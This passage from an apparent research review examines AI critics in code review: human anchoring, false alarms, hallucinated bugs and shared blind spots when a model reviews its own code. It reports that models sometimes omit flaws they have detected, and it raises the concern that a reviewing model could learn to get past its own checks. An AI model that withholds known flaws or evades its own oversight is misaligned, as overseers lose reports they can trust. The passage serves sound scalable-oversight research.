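| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of inserted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean; median) | 42; 37 | 56; 42 | 57; 50 |
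| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers with GPT-4's review reported about 50% more issues than those without help, but they found no more of the inserted flaws. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The inserted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues found by unassisted developers averaged 1.8, and the other issues raised by GPT-4 averaged 1.6. For instance, GPT-4 suggested that one method might benefit from explanatory comments, although the code was quite self-explanatory. It missed a serious bug in another program, which used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

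Tufano and colleagues conclude that the critic didn't help with high-severity issues, by which they mean the inserted flaws. The label somewhat overstates the severity of a group that includes outdated documentation, and the two outside developers agreed with each other only modestly. Even so, the inserted flaws were clearly more serious than most of the issues GPT-4 added.

Reviews took longer on average with either form of help, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even a review with no errors takes time to read and check. Developers who had the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote theirs from scratch. They were also barely more confident in the result. Tufano and colleagues suggest this is because a list of flaws does little to help a reviewer understand the program.

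These results all come from a small sample. In the team's statistical model, the odds of finding an inserted flaw were almost exactly the same with and without GPT-4's review. But the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.5 to 2, so the review might have halved or doubled the odds. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be too small and ask others to repeat it.

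### Did the reviewers stop looking?

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted flaws on average, and the final reviews based on them contained 50%. The developers had therefore found few of the flaws that GPT-4 missed, even though developers without help found half of all the flaws. If they had kept GPT-4's 42% and then searched for the rest as successfully as unassisted developers did, they would have reached about

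0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71,

or 71%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to what is often called *anchoring*. The reviewers concentrated on the places that the supplied comments pointed to and did less searching of their own.

The calculation assumes, however, that the flaws GPT-4 finds are no easier for people to find than the ones it misses. If GPT-4 had listed only flaws that the developers would have found anyway, they could have searched just as hard as they would have without the list and still finished at 50%. We therefore can't tell from the number of flaws found whether the developers were anchored by the list or GPT-4 found only the easy flaws.

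The lines that people commented on are better evidence of anchoring. Reviewers who were given GPT-4's review each covered about as many lines as unassisted reviewers, but they tended to choose the same lines as each other. In total, the assisted reviewers commented on 371 different lines and the unassisted reviewers on 484. In the Java version of a program that converts numbers, three unassisted reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three assisted reviewers raised only three. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because all the assisted reviewers of a program received the same comments and kept most of them. Assisted reviewers also added fewer issues of their own (11.8 − 7.1 = 4.7, against 7.7 for unassisted reviewers), though GPT-4 had already listed some of what they would have written. Anchoring is therefore likely, but the experiment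 doesn't show how strong it was.

Anchoring can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 85 practitioners and students reviewed code with or without seeing an existing comment. Seeing a comment helped people notice particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment that draws attention to the wrong place does the most harm when nobody else will look at the code. A second reviewer might catch what the first missed, but less reliably if both started with the same list of comments.

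### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. McAleese and colleagues asked raters how thorough a critique was and which critique they preferred, while Tufano and colleagues counted known flaws. Assisted developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also reported more issues, and raters might well have judged their reviews more thorough if asked. The different measures can't be the whole explanation, because the raters at OpenAI had a bug description to check each critique against, so length alone shouldn't have impressed them much.

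The critics also differed, and this probably matters more. CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to find bugs, and it caught many more inserted bugs than unassisted contractors did. GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt found 42% of the flaws, slightly fewer than the 50% that unassisted developers found. Both experiments would fit a rule that a person with a critic does about as well as the better of the two would alone, and seldom much better. In OpenAI's experiment, the assisted reviewers were about as thorough as the critic. Developers given GPT-4's reviews did as well as developers without help, and those given the complete reviews did nearly as well as the reviews themselves. Three cases measured in two ways are limited evidence for this rule, but if it holds, whether a critic helps depends on how it compares with the particular reviewer on the bugs that matter.

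Differences in the participants and the code are consistent with the same explanation. OpenAI's contractors sometimes lacked knowledge that their tasks required, which the critic may have been able to supply. Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, so their participants had less need for help.

The way the comments were presented explains little of the difference between the two experiments' results, because it was nearly the same in both. The comments were already there when reviewers began, and reviewers could keep or delete them. Neither experiment had people read the code before they saw the comments.

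### Newer critics

Both experiments used critics from the GPT-4 generation, and current models are far more capable. If assisted reviewers do about as well as their critic, a much better critic should help them catch many more bugs. No controlled experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by counting the bugs people find with a newer critic. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests the latest review agents on their own, but its evidence on human reviewers is still a controlled study with the same findings as Tufano and colleagues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) leaves experiments on how human and automated reviewers can work together to future work.

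Other recent studies come close to the question but don't answer it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code with planted faults, but it varied only whether a label attributed the code to a language model. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) concerns whether reviewers accept suggested changes. In a developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), respondents said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews.

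Experiments outside code review suggest that help from a strong model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or a factual claim was true. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, however, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the questions it got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the two changes almost cancel:

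0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

A second form of help, with a Gemini model, raised overall accuracy by two points but lowered people's accuracy by a similar amount on the cases that model got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

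Reading a critique is a different task from choosing between a model's answers, because the reader doesn't have to accept the model's work. If the critic reports a bug, the reader at least has a claim to check. But if it misses one, the reader may be reassured, much as they would be by a wrong answer. An average over all bugs can hide this effect, so a new experiment on code review should report separately on the bugs the critic missed and how many of them people find with and without its help.

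Programmers may also be poor at checking claims about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result, which language models had written for short functions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and were about equally confident on both.

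Some of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but the explanations didn't help overall. People judged assertions less accurately with a poor explanation than with a good one, and were more confident with a poor explanation than with none. The explanations described what an assertion does and didn't criticise anything, so the result applies only loosely to critiques. But it weakens the assumption that people can easily check a claim about code once someone has stated it for them.

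### Comments at once or on request

If early comments anchor reviewers, a critic could comment only when someone asks for help. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests with an assistant that was based on OpenAI's o4-mini model and could look up the rest of the code and the written requirements. For one pull request, the assistant supplied a summary and a list of possible problems before the person began. For the other, it only answered questions. The team designed this second version partly in response to the anchoring that Tufano and colleagues had reported.

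Most participants preferred to get the review up front, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions instead when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One participant felt "a bit colored" by the suggestions and worried about missing other problems while focusing on them. Another thought that even with an imperfect tool, people would miss far fewer issues than they do today. The study relied on interviews and observation and didn't count the bugs people found, so it can't show who was right. People may well prefer the arrangement that anchors them most, because a ready-made list also saves them the most effort.

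Other ways of withholding information may reduce anchoring but also make the help less useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked factual claims did worse on claims the model got wrong when they saw its judgement and reasoning. They showed no sign of this over-reliance when they saw only search results or a debate between models. But those forms of help also didn't improve their accuracy on claims the model got right, and people may have ignored them.

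The WirelessCar participant who worried about being influenced suggested that the reviewer ask the assistant for a summary of the code, look for problems alone, and only then ask whether there were any others. Tufano and colleagues similarly recommend showing the critic's comments after the reviewer has finished a manual inspection. They don't expect this to save time, but it would keep the reviewer's first search independent of the critic and show which bugs each had found alone.

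## How often do critics report bugs that are not there, and what does that cost?

CriticGPT invented bugs more often than human reviewers did, but less often than ChatGPT. The most careful count for newer models covers criticisms of scientific papers, not code, and experts judged roughly 14% to 18% of those criticisms wrong or unclear. How much such mistakes matter depends on how long a false comment takes to check and how useful a true one is.

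### Nitpicks, exaggerations and inventions

McAleese and colleagues asked raters about nitpicks and hallucinated bugs separately. A reader can usually recognise a nitpick quickly and move on, but may need to do real work to establish that a hallucinated bug doesn't exist. The team's published samples contain both, as well as comments that fall in between.

In one sample, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's solution checked whether the file's full path began with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this is insecure, because an attacker could use a symlink (a file that points to another location) or a directory with a similar name. The flaw is real and serious, since the function would open "/safedir_old/passwords", which begins with the same text. CriticGPT's suggested replacement would block the similar directory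 name but would not, by itself, block the symlink.

CriticGPT made two further comments on the same code. One was that opening the file only for reading ignores uses that need writing and could create vulnerabilities. The task never mentioned writing, and read-only access is safer if anything. The other was that printing error messages could expose sensitive details and that catching every error can cause trouble. This is reasonable style advice, but CriticGPT presented it as a security risk. The critique ended with the statement that the issues "must be addressed", without indicating that one mattered far more than the rest. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other two.

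A sample about encrypting and decrypting a string contains a plainer nitpick. CriticGPT commented that the code doesn't handle messages that aren't strings. That is true, but the task specifies a string. In the same critique, CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the decryption function returns raw bytes where the user would expect text.

For a hallucinated bug, we can look at another solution to the encryption task. CriticGPT made two specific comments:

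- The code throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message.
- The code imports its encryption library under the name "Crypto" and not under the library's "preferred" name, "Cryptodome", which risks a clash with an outdated library.

McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment is hallucinated, but they don't say which. The comment about the tag is right, since the decryption function never checks it. The comment about the import name is almost certainly the false one. The pycryptodome library normally installs itself as "Crypto", and a separate package, pycryptodomex, installs as "Cryptodome". The comment is partly right, because pycryptodome does clash with the older PyCrypto library if someone installs both. But a reviewer can't learn any of this from the code. If she trusts the comment and changes the name,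 the program will stop working on any machine that has only pycryptodome.

### How the critics and people compared

Unassisted people wrote the fewest hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by people with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT with only a prompt. McAleese and colleagues plot the rates as bars without printing the values, so the order is more reliable than any exact percentage. They describe the models' rates as much higher than people's, and CriticGPT's as substantially lower than ChatGPT's but still "quite high".

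These rates count critiques rather than individual comments, so a critique with one false comment and five good ones counts the same as one that is false throughout. This gives people who write short reviews an advantage. The rates are also less certain than those for inserted bugs, because raters had a description of each inserted bug to check critiques against but no such reference for a critique's other claims. Raters may have believed false claims that were plausible enough, in which case the real rate of hallucinated bugs is higher than the measured one.

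### Why thorough critics invent more

Each comment gives a critic another chance to find a particular bug and another chance to be wrong. Suppose that every comment has a 30% chance of identifying a given bug and a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others (both numbers are invented). Then critiques of different lengths would do as follows:

| Comments in the critique | Chance of finding the bug | Chance of at least one false comment |
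|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 28% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 4 | 76% | 48% |
| 5 | 83% | 56% |

The comments are equally reliable in every row. In practice, they probably become less reliable as a critique gets longer, because once the obvious problems are covered, any further comments have to be about weaker ones. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported more nonexistent bugs were also more likely to catch real ones.

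A model can seem better at finding errors than it is just by reporting more of them. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared models with human experts at labelling errors in AI-written comments that explain code. The models applied error labels more often than the experts did, particularly the labels for comments that are too generic or lack detail. In one comparison, higher recall seemed to come mainly from applying more labels rather than from recognising the errors the experts had labelled more accurately.

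McAleese and colleagues varied how much CriticGPT's search favoured longer critiques and plotted the resulting trade-off between comprehensiveness and spurious claims. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. Both axes are based on how often raters preferred one critic to another in that respect, so the curve shows how critics compare but not how many false comments come with each additional real bug found.

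Changing the length of the critiques only trades precision against recall, whereas better training can improve both. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources. When the team applied the search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never very precise.

The team doesn't know which point on the curve is best for training a code-writing model. To find out, they would have to collect separate ratings and train a new model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

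### What people added by deleting

People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as the critic's own but had fewer spurious claims, a better tradeoff than models achieved alone. They did this mostly by filtering the critic's comments, deleting them more often than they reworded them or added their own.

The contractors must have been more likely to delete false comments than true ones, since deleting at random would have removed real bugs too. For example, if a critique has four true comments and two false ones, deleting one false comment raises the share that is true from 67% to 80% without losing a true one. Contractors could get information that the search lacked by running the code or checking a library's manual. The search chooses between critiques by their reward model scores.

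Critiques that people wrote with a critic's help still contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than those they wrote alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated flaw. McAleese and colleagues also worry that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse. One rater's mistaken belief that "Cryptodome" is the correct name may be lost among thousands of other ratings, but if the same critic convinces every rater of it, the reward model will learn it as a rule.

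### How often newer models are wrong

Most of the recent evidence on code concerns verdicts on whether code is correct, not individual review comments. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more mistaken judgements when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. This is a concern for critique models, because their purpose is to explain what is wrong.

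A possible reason is that asking for a fix suggests there is something to fix. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes an experiment at the telecoms company that went further. The researchers asked the model for a critical review and told it to "include only things to improve", which left it no way to report that the code was fine. In the first round of a survey about the results, eight experienced developers liked some suggestions, such as more meaningful variable names, but described other reviews as irrelevant or completely incorrect.

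Many false alarms come from misreading the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) manually examined why eight models had rejected correct functions. The two best were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so these results are about an older generation. In 33% of cases the model had hallucinated, for instance by criticising statements that weren't in the function or claiming the code missed a requirement that it met. In another 19% it had misunderstood the code. Less often, it objected to the use of something it couldn't see, such as part of Java's standard library. A person can quickly dismiss a complaint about a line that doesn't exist, but needs longer to recognise a misunderstanding of real code.

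Better access to the code should reduce false complaints about things a model can't see. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical issues when it could read the whole repository and run code. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests. If the original passes them all, the complaint is much less credible. The filter depends on tests good enough to reveal the bug, and a reviewer is often most needed where such tests don't exist.

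Two other figures for code are harder to interpret. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judged whether projects written by coding agents broke explicit rules, and it agreed with the majority of human experts 85.2% of the time. The other 14.8% combines false alarms with missed violations. The most favourable figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes a reviewer whose agents check each suspected bug before reporting it. Anthropic reports that, in its internal use, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate is probably higher, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

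*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives clearer numbers, though it studied AI reviews of Nature-family papers written by people, not reviews of code. Scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. A criticism counted as correct if the issue existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct (average per paper) |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer | 92.3% |
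| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% |

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. This limit probably improved the models' precision, since they could leave out their weaker points. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as the scientists judged GPT-5.2's criticisms to be wrong.

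The models' correct criticisms were more significant on average than those of the top-rated human, so the models were not simply nitpicking. But being too critical of minor issues was one of the three weaknesses that explained most of their incorrect criticisms. The line between a nitpick and a false claim may therefore be blurry in practice, because a minor complaint becomes false when the critic presents it as a serious one.

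### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a comment is worth showing to a developer. Its expected value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that a real bug caught now saves 60 minutes later, that checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 15 (all three costs are invented). A comment that is 80% likely to be right is then worth

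0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 40 minutes.

The comment breaks even when its probability of being right is

(5 + 15) / (60 + 15) ≈ 27%.

So if the bug would be serious, it makes sense to show a comment that is probably wrong. The threshold rises quickly for less important bugs, and it also depends on how easy the comment is to check. With the cost of a false alarm still at 15 minutes, the break-even probabilities are:

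| Time saved if the bug is real | 3 minutes to check | 5 minutes to check | 10 minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24% | 27% | 33% |
| 20 minutes | 51% | 57% | 71% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 80% | 100% |

A nitpick that saves 3 minutes but takes 5 minutes to check isn't worth showing, even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about style comments, using the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

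The checking times in the table are realistic for at least one kind of report. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied warnings from static analysis, which looks for bugs in code without running it. Reviewers at a company needed about 10 minutes to validate a warning, and about 3 minutes when a language model had explained it. This suggests that a clear explanation can make weaker comments worth showing. However, faster checks aren't necessarily accurate, because a persuasive explanation might also lead reviewers to accept a false warning quickly.

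By this rule, the accuracy of 82% to 86% in the study of scientific papers would be more than good enough for serious bugs. OpenAI still put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall. One reason is that false alarms also affect how developers treat later comments. If each false alarm led a developer to ignore one real bug, at a loss of 60 minutes, the total loss per false alarm would rise from 15 to 75 minutes and the break-even probability from 27% to 59%. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is technically.

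The rule also requires the critic to estimate fairly well how likely each comment is to be right. Trębacz and colleagues report that giving their reviewer more computation mostly improved these estimates and reduced false alarms, at least on issues that people had already identified. They also let teams tell the reviewer how much to report, from only critical failures it is certain about to as many findings as possible. That seems sensible, since a bug in a payment system does more harm than one in a notebook.

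### When no person reads the comments

False alarms do less harm when a check is used only to train a code-writing model, because no developer spends five minutes on each complaint or loses trust in the tool. A missed flaw, however, means the model is rewarded for bad code and becomes more likely to write similar code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore prefer training checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

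Some of those false alarms do little damage. If training compares several solutions to the same task, a false complaint that lowers every solution's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Random errors also tend to average out over many tasks, but systematic errors don't, because the model can learn to write code that avoids the false complaint. If a check always objected to opening files for reading only, the model would learn to open them for writing as well, which is worse. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a check may produce overly cautious or stylised code.

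A deployed reviewer can also describe the code correctly and still raise a false alarm, because it has to guess what the developer wanted and may flag behaviour that was intended. Trębacz and colleagues expect that using one model for both jobs could make it bad at both.

CriticGPT partly fits both categories. Its critiques were meant to improve training data, which favours catching as many flaws as possible, but a person had to read them first, and false critiques could mislead that person.

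## Which bugs do critics miss, and do they report all they can detect?

A critic can miss a bug because it can't detect it, or because it detects it but leaves it out of the critique. Experiments on summaries in 2022 found signs that models leave out flaws they can detect, but an attempt to measure this for code was inconclusive. The evidence about bugs critics fail to detect is better. An early version of CriticGPT gave people no significant help with hard contest problems, and models tend to overlook the mistakes of models similar to themselves.

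### Generating, detecting and stating

Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to write a good answer, tell whether an answer is flawed, and state the flaw so that a person can check it. They trained one model on all three tasks together, so they expected that if it could recognise a mistake in one task, it could also do so in the others. To put the abilities on the same scale, they measured how much each one helps to choose between two answers to the same question.

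| Ability | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Generating | Take one answer, with no choice |
| Detecting | Sample two answers and keep the one the model rates as less likely to be flawed |
| Stating | Sample two answers, have the model criticise each, and keep the one whose critique a person finds less severe (an invalid critique counts as least severe) |

One of the scores was a win rate against the model's ordinary answers. Choosing at random from a pair of answers gives 50%. Always choosing the better one gives 75%, because when it is compared with a random member of the pair, half of the comparisons are wins and half are ties with itself (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). If detecting scored 62% and stating scored 57% (invented numbers), the gap would be 5 points.

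On summaries, choosing among answers by detecting flaws or by stating them worked better than taking a single answer, and detecting worked better than stating. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detecting and stating stayed about the same size. Detecting also worked better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Stating worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

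The method favours stating flaws over detecting them, because someone checks whether each critique is valid, and detection has no such check. A model that names a digit at random in a wrong sum will sometimes be right, and the check discards its wrong guesses. The gap on summaries is therefore more surprising than the results on addition. Giving people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised the score for stating flaws, but that score still seemed lower than the one for detecting them.

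However, a model can detect that an answer is probably flawed without finding a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a particular labeler whose answers often attract criticism. Some of the gap may come from judgments like this, which a critic couldn't turn into a useful comment.

### Why unstated flaws matter for oversight

If a model can produce a good answer but can't explain what is wrong with a worse one, people who rely on its critiques may rate both equally. Training on those ratings doesn't teach the model to prefer the good answer, and may lead it towards answers whose flaws are hard to explain. If a model could state every flaw it detects, people would have a chance to catch any misleading answer the model can recognise.

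A critic can be useful even if a detector does better on the flaws people already know about. One could skip the critique and train directly on the detector's score, but the detector learns from human labels, so it also learns people's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No label marks code as faulty because of it, so a detector has no examples of it to learn from. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a person might then recognise it as real.

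### The attempt to measure the gap for code

McAleese and colleagues tried to repeat the comparison for code. They trained classifiers on pairs of good and bad programs to estimate the probability that a program is good, and chose the training data that worked best for recognising inserted bugs. Small classifiers performed poorly, which was partly reassuring because it suggested that contractors hadn't left an obvious trace when they inserted the bugs.

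McAleese and colleagues used the classifier to estimate the gap between what the model could detect and what the critic reported. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If the classifier had captured everything the model could detect, critics built on similar models should have found hardly any of these bugs. The team tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to extract everything the model can detect, and left the gap to future work.

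The form of the two tasks may explain part of the difference. The classifier gives a probability immediately, while a critic writes several comments and may work out the problem as it writes. The critic also doesn't have to decide whether the program is faulty overall. It can list four suspicions and get credit for the one that is right. So the 54% shows that the classifier was a poor measure of what could be detected, but it doesn't show that critics report everything they detect. They missed the other 46%, and there is no way to tell how many of those bugs a better method would have led them to report.

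Models that write out their reasoning before answering allow a more direct measurement. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models recommendation tasks that contained a faulty premise and compared their reasoning with their final answers. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven models, the reasoning identified the faulty premise but the final answer didn't mention it. That is 27% of the responses whose reasoning identified the premise as faulty, and the rate ranged from 12% to 73% depending on the type of error. Making a recommendation is a different task from writing a critique, and a model asked to find faults would probably omit fewer of them. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that models report the problems they detect. A deployed reviewer such as OpenAI's, which prioritizes precision, omits some of them by design.

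### The contest-programming experiment

To test whether critiques help people judge code correctly, McAleese and colleagues used problems similar to those in programming contests, where a test suite shows whether a solution works. For each problem, they collected one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the critiques raised it only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

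The team suspects that the critic had too little computation compared with the model that wrote the solutions. Problems hard enough to challenge the contractors were also hard for ChatGPT, which needed many attempts to produce a passing solution. If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, for example, the pair of solutions takes about 50 attempts to produce, while the critic gets one attempt at each solution. A model that usually gets a problem wrong may also judge the wrong solution to be correct.

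This explanation is plausible but untested, since the team didn't study what happens when the critic gets much more computation. The critic was also an early one, without the search procedure that made CriticGPT's later critiques more thorough. Another possible reason is that a critic that criticizes every program will criticize both solutions, and the reader then has to work out which criticisms are serious. An input that makes one of the two solutions fail would settle the contractor's choice. Deng and colleagues' Arbiter can often produce such an input, so repeating the experiment with a critic like it might well give a different result.

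### Flaws with no line to quote

CriticGPT ties its comments to quoted passages. This format works much better for a wrong comparison or a missing check in a particular function than for a bug that arises from several distant parts of a program.

Missing features pose a similar problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had language models review 30 pieces of work in Korean, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the originals and then planted five errors in each, one of every type. The share of planted errors that two of the reviewers found varied a great deal by type:

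| Type of planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 58% |
| Internal inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Context not handled | 13% | 26% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 21% |

Both models found factual errors far more often than missing functionality. GPT-5.4 found hardly more of the missing functions than Claude did, even though it could have compared the work with the original request and Claude was given only the work.

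A program matched reviews to planted errors by line number and shared keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It may have missed some correct comments, because a reviewer may reasonably attach a comment about something missing to a different line. Song also acknowledges that the records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against the model's raw output. These numbers, including the size of the difference between the types, are therefore uncertain. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because a reviewer has to work out what should be there to notice that it's missing.

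### How much computation does a reviewer need?

Trębacz and colleagues tested the Codex reviewer, then based on GPT-5.1-Codex, with different reasoning budgets, using comments that an earlier review model had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had verified. Even with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. Few of these issues are likely to have been as hard to spot as the bugs in the contest programs, because an earlier model had already found them all. The critic's lack of computation may therefore still explain the contest result, despite the reviewer's success here.

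The reviewer consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on the Codex-written code as the budget shrank. The team suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. A coding agent may fix the easy bugs before it submits its work, leaving only the difficult ones. The reviewer could also share the coding agent's blind spots and need more reasoning to get past them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

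The test also can't show how many bugs the reviewer misses altogether, because the test set contains only known bugs. Suppose a code base contains 100 serious bugs, the earlier model found 50 of them, and the new reviewer finds 45 of those 50. Its measured recall is 90%, and whether it finds any of the other 50 doesn't affect that figure. If it finds 45 of them, its true recall is also 90%. If it misses the same kinds of bugs as the earlier model and finds only 5 of them, its true recall is 50%.

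### When the author and the critic are the same model

The same underlying model writes code for Codex and reviews it, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get past its own checks. They can't measure this cleanly, so they track how often the reviewer's comments lead to an edit. This happens for 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% on code written by people, which they take as evidence that oversight has not weakened meaningfully. But this rate covers only bugs that the reviewer comments on, so it isn't affected by bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

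A shared blind spot also makes a clean review less informative. Suppose 30% of changes contain a serious bug and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic catches 80% of the bugs, about 8% of the changes it passes still contain one (0.06/0.76). If it catches only 40% because it makes the same mistakes as the author, about 20% do (0.18/0.88).

A model might miss its own errors for at least two reasons. It may treat its own text more leniently than other text, or it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error wherever it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own text as when it was in the user's message. Adding "Wait"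 after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had been capable of correcting it.

This suggests that a critic should read code as someone else's work, in a separate conversation. But the benefit may be small for mistakes that models really make. Tsui took errors that models had made in mathematics and factual answers and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have been unable to recognise most of the rest, whether the errors appeared to be their own or a user's. The models were fairly weak by current standards, and the tests didn't involve code.

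Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often a solution is right if a checking model has accepted it. If a model solves 70% of problems and 76% of its accepted solutions are right, the gain is 6 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models.

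Shared blind spots are only part of the explanation. Some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model has less left to find. Lu and colleagues found signs of this first check in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

### Does a different critic help?

Using a critic from another company is a remedy only if that critic is good enough. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 contest problems and then review their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program.

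| Author | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own failures, so a model can catch its own mistakes on a second reading. But GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke many more working solutions. In one case, it replaced a correct method for computing a moving median with one that failed.

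These results are about repairing programs, and a repair doesn't prove that the reviewer found the bug. Claude solves 91.4% of the problems unaided, so it could fix most of GPT-5.5's failures by ignoring the draft and writing a new program. One of its fixes only removed formatting that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

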